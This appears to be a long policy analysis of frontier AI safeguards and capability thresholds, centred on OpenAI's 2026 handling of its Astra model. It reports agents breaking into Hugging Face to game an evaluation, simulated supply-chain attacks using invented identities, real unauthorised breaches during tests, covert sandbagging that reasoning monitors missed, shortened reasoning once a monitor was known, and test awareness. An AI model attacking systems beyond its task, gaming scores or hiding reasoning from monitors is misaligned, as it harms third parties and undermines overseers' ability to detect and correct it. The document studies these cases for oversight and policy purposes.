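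Thirty days is enough for some of the tests described earlier. Government testers could compare the model with its predecessor in a few days, spend two weeks on expert red-teaming, and check whether known jailbreaks still work. They could not repeat the laboratory trial with novices, because its 39 sessions would take almost eight weeks at one per working day. The order sets thirty days as the maximum, so a company could offer less.

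The time left after the tests matters just as much. If testers find a serious gap on day 20, the developer must fix it in the remaining 10 days or delay the release. Ten days may be enough to block a particular jailbreak, but probably not to build and properly test a new monitoring system. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer could presumably also release the model on schedule whatever the testers found.

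### Matching safeguards to findings

If testing shows that the public could misuse a model, refusal training and filters are suitable safeguards. The filters are often classifiers, smaller models that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They suit requests that few people have a good reason to make, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. For these requests, preventing misuse matters more than occasionally blocking a student's innocent question.

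Filters are less suitable for dual-use skills, which defenders need as much as attackers do. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may both ask a model to find flaws in the same software, so a filter that blocks the gang's request also blocks the hospital's. The developer can instead offer the full capability only to organisations it has vetted. In OpenAI's framework, the developer then has to show that the people with access won't misuse it. This requires evidence that tests of the model can't provide, such as how the developer checks customers' identities and what happens if somebody steals an account.

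Neither measure helps if somebody steals the weights. OpenAI's fine-tuning brought refusals in gpt-oss close to zero, and a thief with enough skill could do the same to a stolen model. Weight security should therefore be based on what the model can do without safeguards. A company that tested only the public version would see the refusals and might conclude that the weights need little protection.

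If evaluators find that a model takes unauthorised actions, the developer needs monitoring and containment, since there may be no harmful request for the model to refuse. In the new monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the small piece of text a model produces at each step) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

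OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which would be hard to justify for every small model. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost is a good practical reason to measure first, so that the company knows which models need the protection.

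An open-weight developer can rely on almost none of these safeguards. It can still leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to publish the weights. A hazard that a company could manage behind its own interface may therefore rule out an open release.

### Two biology thresholds at Anthropic

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons illustrate how a finding affects the choice of safeguards. The first, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The second, CB-2, covers models that could help more capable people, such as a team with expert members and a moderate budget, make novel weapons that could do far more damage.

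A model that has reached CB-1 but not CB-2 needs safeguards that can stop a beginner. Most beginners will try jailbreaks they find online and give up if these fail, so a good classifier can remove much of the risk. An expert team can spend months looking for a new jailbreak. It can also split its project into questions that look like ordinary research, and its members may have real university posts that would get them through vetting. At CB-2, the developer would therefore need stronger filters, stricter vetting and monitoring that can connect many separate conversations.

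Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the second threshold, although unaided experts would have needed almost twice as long to do its work as to do the work of Claude Opus 5.5. If that decision was wrong, the company may have designed its filters for the wrong kind of attacker. The threshold has also changed. Anthropic's August report lists an updated definition for novel weapons, so a "no" under the old wording is not directly comparable with one under the new wording.

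Skilled people are already a concern. According to CBS News, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. This shows that its monitoring catches some skilled users, but nobody outside the company can tell how many it misses.

### Testing safeguards against the measured capability

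Safeguards need their own tests, and attackers provide the most useful ones. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. It did so because it might in future have to stop attackers more sophisticated than those it could simulate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic made that comparison itself, and matching bounty participants is a lower standard than resisting a state-sponsored team, which Anthropic names as its longer-term aim.

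The arithmetic for ruling out a capability also applies to testing safeguards. If a filter blocks 300 independent attacks without a miss, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of attacks of that kind. The result does not cover new kinds of attack.

Even a well-tested figure does not show whether a safeguard is strong enough. In the invented ransomware example, the model added $40 million a year in expected harm. If the developer will accept $4 million, its safeguards have to remove 90% of the added harm. If the next model would add $400 million, the same safeguards, still removing 90%, would leave $40 million, and the developer would need to remove 99% to get back to $4 million. The same problem arises if the model is unchanged but the evaluators underestimated the harm by a factor of ten.

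Underestimating a model's capabilities can lead a developer to choose inadequate safeguards. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Developers also have to test how safeguards work together. Suppose a filter and a monitor each stop 90% of attacks when tested alone. If they fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, 10% succeed and the monitor adds nothing. Testers can check for this overlap by switching the safeguards off one at a time and then attacking the complete system.

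Outsiders can do some of this work. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company uses third parties to check its claims about both capabilities and safeguards. ITPro reports that, under agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026, Apollo Research will assess whether selected models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect it. Testing both is valuable because a monitor that catches every clumsy attempt may be useless against a model that is good at hiding.

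### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

If-then rules work only for dangers that someone anticipated. A safety case avoids this limitation because the developer must argue that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use it for decisions about developing systems as well as deploying them.

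In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star", because models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability and are harder to make safety arguments about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

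The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and not proceed if that rate reaches a set level. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions there. Developers should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and use checkpoints from the training run to attack their own sandboxes. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

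Several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the managers responsible for a run would also answer for incidents in their performance reviews. The veto is an improvement on a recommendation that leadership can overrule, although everyone who holds one would still work for the company that wants the model. The performance reviews could help too, but they might also tempt a manager to record a borderline incident as a minor one.

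OpenAI's account from November 2026 covers the whole life of a model, and the main safeguard changes at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment. According to IT之家, frontier training environments have no live internet connection, and several layers of isolation separate them from other systems. Staff can also use a "Control Room" to stop output from research models within 35 seconds of giving the order. Deciding to give that order can take much longer, since an alert and its review can take an hour.

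Containment becomes less useful once employees connect a model to the internet and the company's code. After the first safety review, OpenAI therefore depends more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring for data leaks and attempts to get around restrictions. After the second review, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse and misalignment when the public uses the model, on a much larger scale. The model may be the same at all three stages, but the exposure changes, as it did when the benzene moved from a sealed drum to an open tray.

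The separate layers are necessary because any of them can fail. On 20 September 2026, about a month after OpenAI announced stricter network isolation, a research model in training got limited internet access by using a misconfigured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

At the end of November, OpenAI proposed applying the same idea to the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond each agreed threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which every developer can calculate. But perplexity predicts particular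 skills poorly, so two models with the same score could need different safeguards.

### Promises to fill in later

Critics object that the frameworks leave the hardest parts for later and give companies wide discretion. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), ailabwatch complained that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and that the framework's sections on safeguards barely specified how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. A company that promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk commits to very little if it also decides what is sufficient.

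OpenAI was still revising its framework when a model approached Critical in 2026, which supports the first part of this criticism. OpenAI says it can't write a definitive checklist in advance because the right safeguards depend on the release. It also promised to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. Its argument is a fair defence of flexibility in choosing safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the company could not state how much residual risk it would accept.

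Discretion also makes the result depend on who does the assessing. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, and the framework's text would be the same either way.

Anthropic has faced the opposite complaint, that it abandoned a firm commitment. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that it dropped its promise to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk, and that its separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that chief executive Dario Amodei answered with a list of costly things Anthropic had done anyway, including strict biology filters and a delay to Mythos. thezvi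 accepts that these were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and that Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Six weeks is a long time in an industry where the leading US companies are often only months apart. Still, the delay was voluntary, so outsiders would need a commitment from Anthropic to know what it will do when it has more to lose by delaying.

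Both companies say that competition limits what they can promise alone. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. Under these proposals, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block the work if the risk was unacceptable. The final decision would no longer belong to the developer, but the regulator would still need a definition of unacceptable risk, which the companies have not set for their own decisions.

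## Safeguards adopted before the measurement is finished

AI developers have often adopted safeguards before establishing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. When their tests fail to show that the model is below the threshold, they provisionally treat it as if it were above. This requires much less evidence than a finding that the model has crossed the threshold.

### Three earlier cases

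In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy then required these stricter security and misuse rules for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4 had done better than earlier models on tests of weapons-related biology tasks, but the tests had not established whether it had crossed that threshold. Anthropic called its decision precautionary and provisional. It strengthened the security of the model's weights and added classifiers aimed at a narrow range of weapons requests.

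OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its users. OpenAI had tested the system's biology knowledge and its skill at troubleshooting laboratory work, but had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the system as High in biology and released it with refusal training, constant monitoring and account bans. In June, OpenAI had announced that its models were approaching that threshold and described the extra safeguards and testing it was working on.

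In February 2026, OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. It had done well on OpenAI's cyber tests, but the company had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a whole attack by itself. OpenAI added monitoring and reserved some of the riskier security work for vetted users.

In these cases the developer announced the classification together with the product, so the public learned little about how the company had handled the model beforehand. But OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra almost four weeks before releasing the model, which makes the order of events much easier to follow.

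### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI tested Astra in early August 2026, while it was still developing the model. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before based on the results and expert assessments. A model at that level can attack many well-defended systems without human help. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no scores and described the evaluations as preliminary.

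OpenAI immediately paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including during training and evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

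On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI said it was using the time to attack its own research environments and extend its monitoring.

OpenAI has given different reasons for the two-week pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its infrastructure. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, but on the day of that report OpenAI wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold, so the pause came before the finding.

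| Date in 2026 | Evidence at that point | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Agents in a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face; Astra had no part in it | Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case |
| 7 August | Preliminary tests could not rule out Critical | Paused non-compliant Astra work, and monitored all use of Astra with tools |
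| 18 August | Still preliminary | Disclosed the two-week training pause and kept the largest run on hold |
| 28 August | No public finding yet | Restarted the largest run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Further tests and expert trials supported Critical | Designated Astra Critical and announced limited cyber access |
| 3 September | System card with OpenAI's and outside evaluators' results | Began the release |

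OpenAI adopted most of the controls on its own use of Astra before the designation. It restarted its largest training run four days before it announced the finding, because the new requirements were already in place. The finding mattered more for the release, when OpenAI had to decide how much of the model's cyber capability to offer. It gave advanced functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders.

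### Evidence that Astra had reached Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the benchmarks and supervised trials on which OpenAI based the designation. On ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed with the assigned flaw, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it remembered.

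OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A third test had 22 targets based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally. Astra succeeded against 10 and Sol against one.

In the trials on real software, experts watched for safety problems but could not give Astra any ideas. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the security of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

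Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, used different measures. The main result in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is for FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
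| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's designation, since the Critical threshold refers to hardened targets. The different set-ups may explain this, since Irregular tested the model in sandboxes without public internet access, while OpenAI gave it web access and dozens of helpers. Seven failures on the Elite challenges are also compatible with a success rate as high as 35%. The difficulty levels are Irregular's predictions, which were not very accurate, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

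OpenAI's successes count for more than Irregular's failures when deciding on safeguards, because one working attack shows that the model can carry one out. But the threshold requires *many* hardened systems, and OpenAI has publicly described two. The finding of 1 September is firmer than the provisional classification of 7 August, but it is not a simple reading of a score, because OpenAI used judgement to get from two systems to many.

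### Whether Astra stays within its instructions

The safeguards also had to cover attacks that Astra might start without being asked. OpenAI tested for such attacks with the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents were running when they broke into Hugging Face. It planted an easier target in the test system, outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked it.

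The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less comforting result when it simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could not harm anyone. Astra sometimes launched a supply-chain attack, trying to plant malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. In some runs it invented identities to deceive the simulated developers.

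Reports differ on how often this happened. OpenAI's system card lists it in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI wrote on 28 September that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

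These figures cannot come from the same count, because 29.2% of 499 runs is about 146 attacks, not 60. AISI's later comparison may have used other scenarios or another definition of an attack, so it is safest to use each pair only for its own comparison. The first pair suggests that clear instructions reduce the behaviour about thirtyfold. The second suggests that Astra does it between four and five times as often as Sol.

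OpenAI and AISI therefore rank the two models in opposite orders. Both rankings may be right, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. A model can learn to leave neighbouring systems alone and still treat systems on the internet as acceptable targets. Astra may also have suspected in either test that it was in a simulation. AISI found that it often considered this, and warned that the results would be weaker evidence if Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation. In earlier real incidents, however, models from other companies took harmful actions after wrongly describing parts of their surroundings as simulated.

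Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out these findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also leaves out AISI's result, and calls Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The full system card includes the result, so OpenAI had it before the release and published it, but not where most people would look.

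OpenAI released Astra before anyone had finished measuring its tendency to deceive. On one simulated research task, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had only three days with a near-final version of the model.

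### A safeguard that later tests found weaker

On 7 August OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all use of Astra with tools. The monitors read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI had not yet published any measurement of how well such monitoring worked on Astra, and it later reported in the system card that Astra's reasoning gave monitors less information than Sol's did.

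One reason is that Astra has more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI gave each model rules about the form or content of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For passages of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rules 61% of the time and Sol 16%. Astra also needs less written reasoning. AISI estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

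OpenAI then told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Monitors did much better at catching conspicuous actions. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted target, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack.

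Astra hid its behaviour in these tests mostly because OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules. But in one test, Astra wrote much less reasoning after learning that a monitor would read it, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. The monitoring chosen in August is therefore a reasonable defence against an obvious break-in but a poor one against sandbagging, which matters for the next model's capability tests.

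### Containment has to come before the test

Inside the laboratory, evaluators also have to choose how to isolate a model before they know what it can do. To find out how dangerous it is, they switch off some of its safeguards, give it tools and ask it to attack something. If the model is stronger than they expected, the test itself can cause the harm they were trying to measure.

This happened several times in 2026. METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the model was more dangerous in the evaluation than it would have been with a customer.

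OpenAI responded by requiring stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code. It also separated that work from the internet so that a single failure would not give a model access, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and began testing the boundaries continuously with simulated attacks.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Three weeks later, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both companies had therefore stopped some work, although they described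 it differently. Axios noted that neither was stopping development altogether.

AISI had its own incident while comparing two practice networks. It tested seven models in 122 runs and deliberately gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's account in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to slip harmful code into open-source software. These actions are separate from Astra's attacks, which were simulated.

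The instructions named the systems the agents were allowed to attack and several they were not, but did not say what the agents were allowed to do with the internet. According to OpenAI, AISI considers this omission a possible cause of what happened. AISI had also switched off Sol's cyber classifiers to measure its underlying ability. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising because AISI had combined open internet access with disabled classifiers. He describes the set-up correctly, but both choices followed the standard advice for measuring a hazard.

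Evaluators can reduce the danger in a few ways, but each makes the measurement worse. They can cut off the internet, as Irregular did for Astra and as OpenAI did with an updated, offline version of ExploitGym, but the test then misses what the model could have done with online help. They can simulate the internet, as AISI did in its later test of Astra, but the model may detect the simulation. Or they can keep a live connection and have people watch every run, which is slow and expensive and fails if the model acts faster than they do.

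A sensible rule would be to contain a model during testing as if it had the strongest capability it might plausibly have, and to relax containment only after the results are in. OpenAI has adopted something close to this rule. It now applies its strictest security to all work with Astra and all other cyber-related workloads, whatever each test is likely to show. It also sends recommended controls to outside testers who run higher-risk evaluations.

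Stricter containment also delays measurement, because a paused evaluation produces no results. OpenAI tried to limit this delay by moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

The new controls did not prevent the incident of 20 September, when a research model in training got limited internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused almost all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days. Astra was already on sale by then. OpenAI had used the August pause to strengthen its safeguards before a release. The September pause came after those safeguards had failed, and it also stopped the tests that might have shown what else the models could do.

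### What a provisional classification costs

The main argument for adopting safeguards early is that measurement takes time. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a finding. If it had waited for the finding before adding safeguards, its staff would have spent those days developing a Critical model under controls that had already failed in July with weaker models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave another reason in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), describing an "incredible feeling of urgency" to raise standards and prepare for similar models from other developers.

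However, a provisional classification can outlast the doubt that led to it. OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology in July 2025. Fourteen months later, its system card still says that the company treats Astra as High as a precaution, and that laboratory studies may eventually change this conclusion. OpenAI bases the classification on four tests and counts refusals as correct answers in case they hide a real ability.

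| Biology test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra is above the threshold on two tests, and on a third, the tacit knowledge test, only if refusals count as correct. Counting them this way is cautious, but it can make the High classification reinforce itself. OpenAI trains its models to refuse more biology questions because it treats the models as High. More refusals raise the adjusted score, which is then a reason to keep treating them as High.

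OpenAI could avoid this by running these tests on a helpful-only version, as it did for most of its tests of the Critical biology threshold. The result might well be the same, since Astra passes two thresholds without adjustment. But OpenAI thinks the tests in the last two rows may be saturated and is considering retiring both. The remaining two tests support opposite conclusions.

Once the safeguards are in place, a developer also has little reason to find out whether the model is above the threshold, especially if that takes a large and expensive laboratory trial. If the model is above it, the safeguards stay. If it is below, the developer could remove some of them, but would have to defend that decision in public and might have to reverse it for the next model.

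OpenAI can answer that its effort is better spent on the next threshold. For Astra, it introduced three new tests for the Critical level in biology, based on unpublished experiments, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists on how to recognise and prepare for that level. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests now in use. This is a fair answer if the High safeguards have few drawbacks and the next model will probably need them anyway, but a weaker one if they prevent a lot of useful work.

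OpenAI did not leave the cyber classification unresolved in this way, probably because it was holding up the company's work. Until OpenAI had met its own requirements, much of its work on Astra was at a standstill and it could not release the model. The biology classification never stopped a release, so OpenAI could leave it unresolved. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that developers finish measuring when provisional safeguards delay their work or releases.

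Much of the burden falls on users instead. SecureBio found that Astra's biology safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but also 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If users made 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one (a ratio invented for illustration), the newer safeguards would refuse about 2,200 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one they stopped. That may be worthwhile if the harmful request could lead to an epidemic, but it is harder to defend while OpenAI has not established that the model could help a novice cause one.

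In cybersecurity the effect on defenders is larger. Security teams often write a trial attack to check whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. In this case OpenAI had measured the capability before it asked users to accept the restriction. It also admitted before the release that the safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately intends and might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security.

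## Arguments for and against measuring first

The Astra case supports both sides of the argument about measuring first. OpenAI could justify its cyber restrictions because it had measured the capability, but it also had to protect the model before the measurement was finished.

### Safeguards that fit the threat

A developer that chooses safeguards before measuring the hazard may protect against the wrong attack. In the invented ransomware example, the model helped the gang only with reaching the important machines once the gang was inside the network. A developer that guessed wrong might have built a filter for deceptive emails, which would interfere with legitimate marketing work without reducing the added risk.

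A capability score alone doesn't prevent this mistake. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safeguards based on capability thresholds are hard to justify or calibrate, because nobody has tied them to a particular way of causing harm.

However, safeguards often take longer to build than tests take to run. Expert red-teaming can take two weeks, while a new filter may take months, because the developer has to collect examples, train a classifier, have people attack it and fix the gaps they find. A developer that starts building the filter only after the tests must either delay the release or let people use the model without it.

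In 2025, Google sped up its work on safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed its early-warning threshold for cyber attacks, according to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). The model had not reached the dangerous level, but Google thought a revision in the next few months might.

Measuring first is more useful for some safeguards than for others. A biology filter has to recognise particular kinds of request, so its designers need to know which ones matter. Protecting the weights, recording what agents do and keeping test machines off the internet help against many kinds of misuse and accident, so a developer can start on those before it has any test results.

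### Proportionate costs and competition

Measuring first can also keep the burden of safeguards in proportion to the risk. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) presents such commitments as a way to prepare for AI risks without slowing development unnecessarily.

But testing takes time, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Waiting may also be a safety risk. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) describes a dilemma in which developing AI too fast could cause a catastrophe, while going too slowly could let somebody less cautious cause one.

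A company could use the argument from competition against any test or safeguard, since it can always regard its rivals as less cautious. Unnecessary safeguards, such as a filter that refuses harmless questions, also put a company at a competitive disadvantage, and a good test can show that a model doesn't need them. Competition is therefore a better reason to test quickly than to skip testing.

Competition also gives companies more reason to interpret vague thresholds leniently. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of the first company frameworks from 2023, gives the example of an Anthropic threshold that depended on whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse.

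### What a test is worth

The value of a test depends on how it could change the choice of safeguards. In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model poses a severe hazard. Heavy safeguards cost 10 and prevent the harm completely. Light safeguards cost nothing, but they allow a loss of 100 if the hazard is severe and none otherwise.

Without a test, light safeguards have an expected cost of 20% × 100 = 20, so the developer should pay 10 for the heavy ones. With a perfect test, it pays for heavy safeguards only when the hazard is severe:

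20% × 10 = 2.

Now suppose the test misses 30% of severe hazards but never raises a false alarm. It will detect a severe hazard 14% of the time and miss one 6% of the time. If the developer follows the result, its expected cost is

14% × 10 + 6% × 100 = 7.4.

This is still less than 10, so the test is worth up to 2.6 to the developer, compared with 8 for a perfect test. But if the loss is 1,000, following the same test costs

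14% × 10 + 6% × 1,000 = 61.4.

| What the developer does | Expected cost if the loss is 100 | Expected cost if the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses light safeguards | 20 | 200 |
| Always uses heavy safeguards | 10 | 10 |
| Follows a perfect test | 2 | 2 |
| Follows a test that misses 30% of severe hazards | 7.4 | 61.4 |

A reassuring result from the imperfect test lowers the chance of a severe hazard from 20% to about 7% (6% ÷ 86%). If the hazard would cause a loss of 100, the expected loss without heavy safeguards is then about 7, which is less than the safeguards cost. If it would cause a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is about 70, and the developer should keep the heavy safeguards whatever the test finds. The same is true for any loss above about 143.

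If the loss is 1,000, a reassuring result could justify light safeguards only if the test missed fewer than about 4% of severe hazards. Evaluators would also have to know the miss rate, which is hard to establish when a model may underperform on purpose or someone may later publish a better scaffold.

The same test is useful in a different way to a developer that initially considers a severe hazard less likely. If the chance of a severe hazard is only 5% and the loss is 100, light safeguards are the best choice without a test, with an expected loss of 5. Following the test lowers the expected loss to 1.85, because the developer adds heavy safeguards when the test detects a severe hazard. An imperfect test can therefore justify adding safeguards even if it isn't good enough to justify removing them.

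Analysts call this calculation value-of-information analysis. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), which builds on the Red Book, discusses it as a way to plan risk assessments. Information has value in this sense only if it could change a particular decision. The imperfect test is worth nothing to a developer facing a loss of 1,000, even though the result might interest scientists.

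The National Research Council thinks the formal method will suit only a few assessments, because analysts would have to predict how a decision-maker will respond to each possible result, and few analysts have training in the method. For other cases, the Council suggests a written argument explaining how a study could change a decision and what the change would improve. Analysts should also consider the harm that could occur before the study is finished.

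### Judging the facts before interests intrude

Managers who have already paid for a filter may want the assessment to show that the model needs it. Measuring the hazard first gives them less reason to prefer one result. The Red Book separated assessment from management partly to protect the science from this kind of pressure.

In 1991 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an article criticizing US agencies for mixing policy judgements into their risk assessments by relying on very cautious assumptions. According to the article, this made it hard for readers to tell serious hazards from trivial ones and led agencies to spend too much on very small threats. The same criticism could apply to OpenAI's decision to count refusals as correct answers in Astra's biology tests, but OpenAI also reported the scores without this adjustment, so readers can see how much it affected the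 results.

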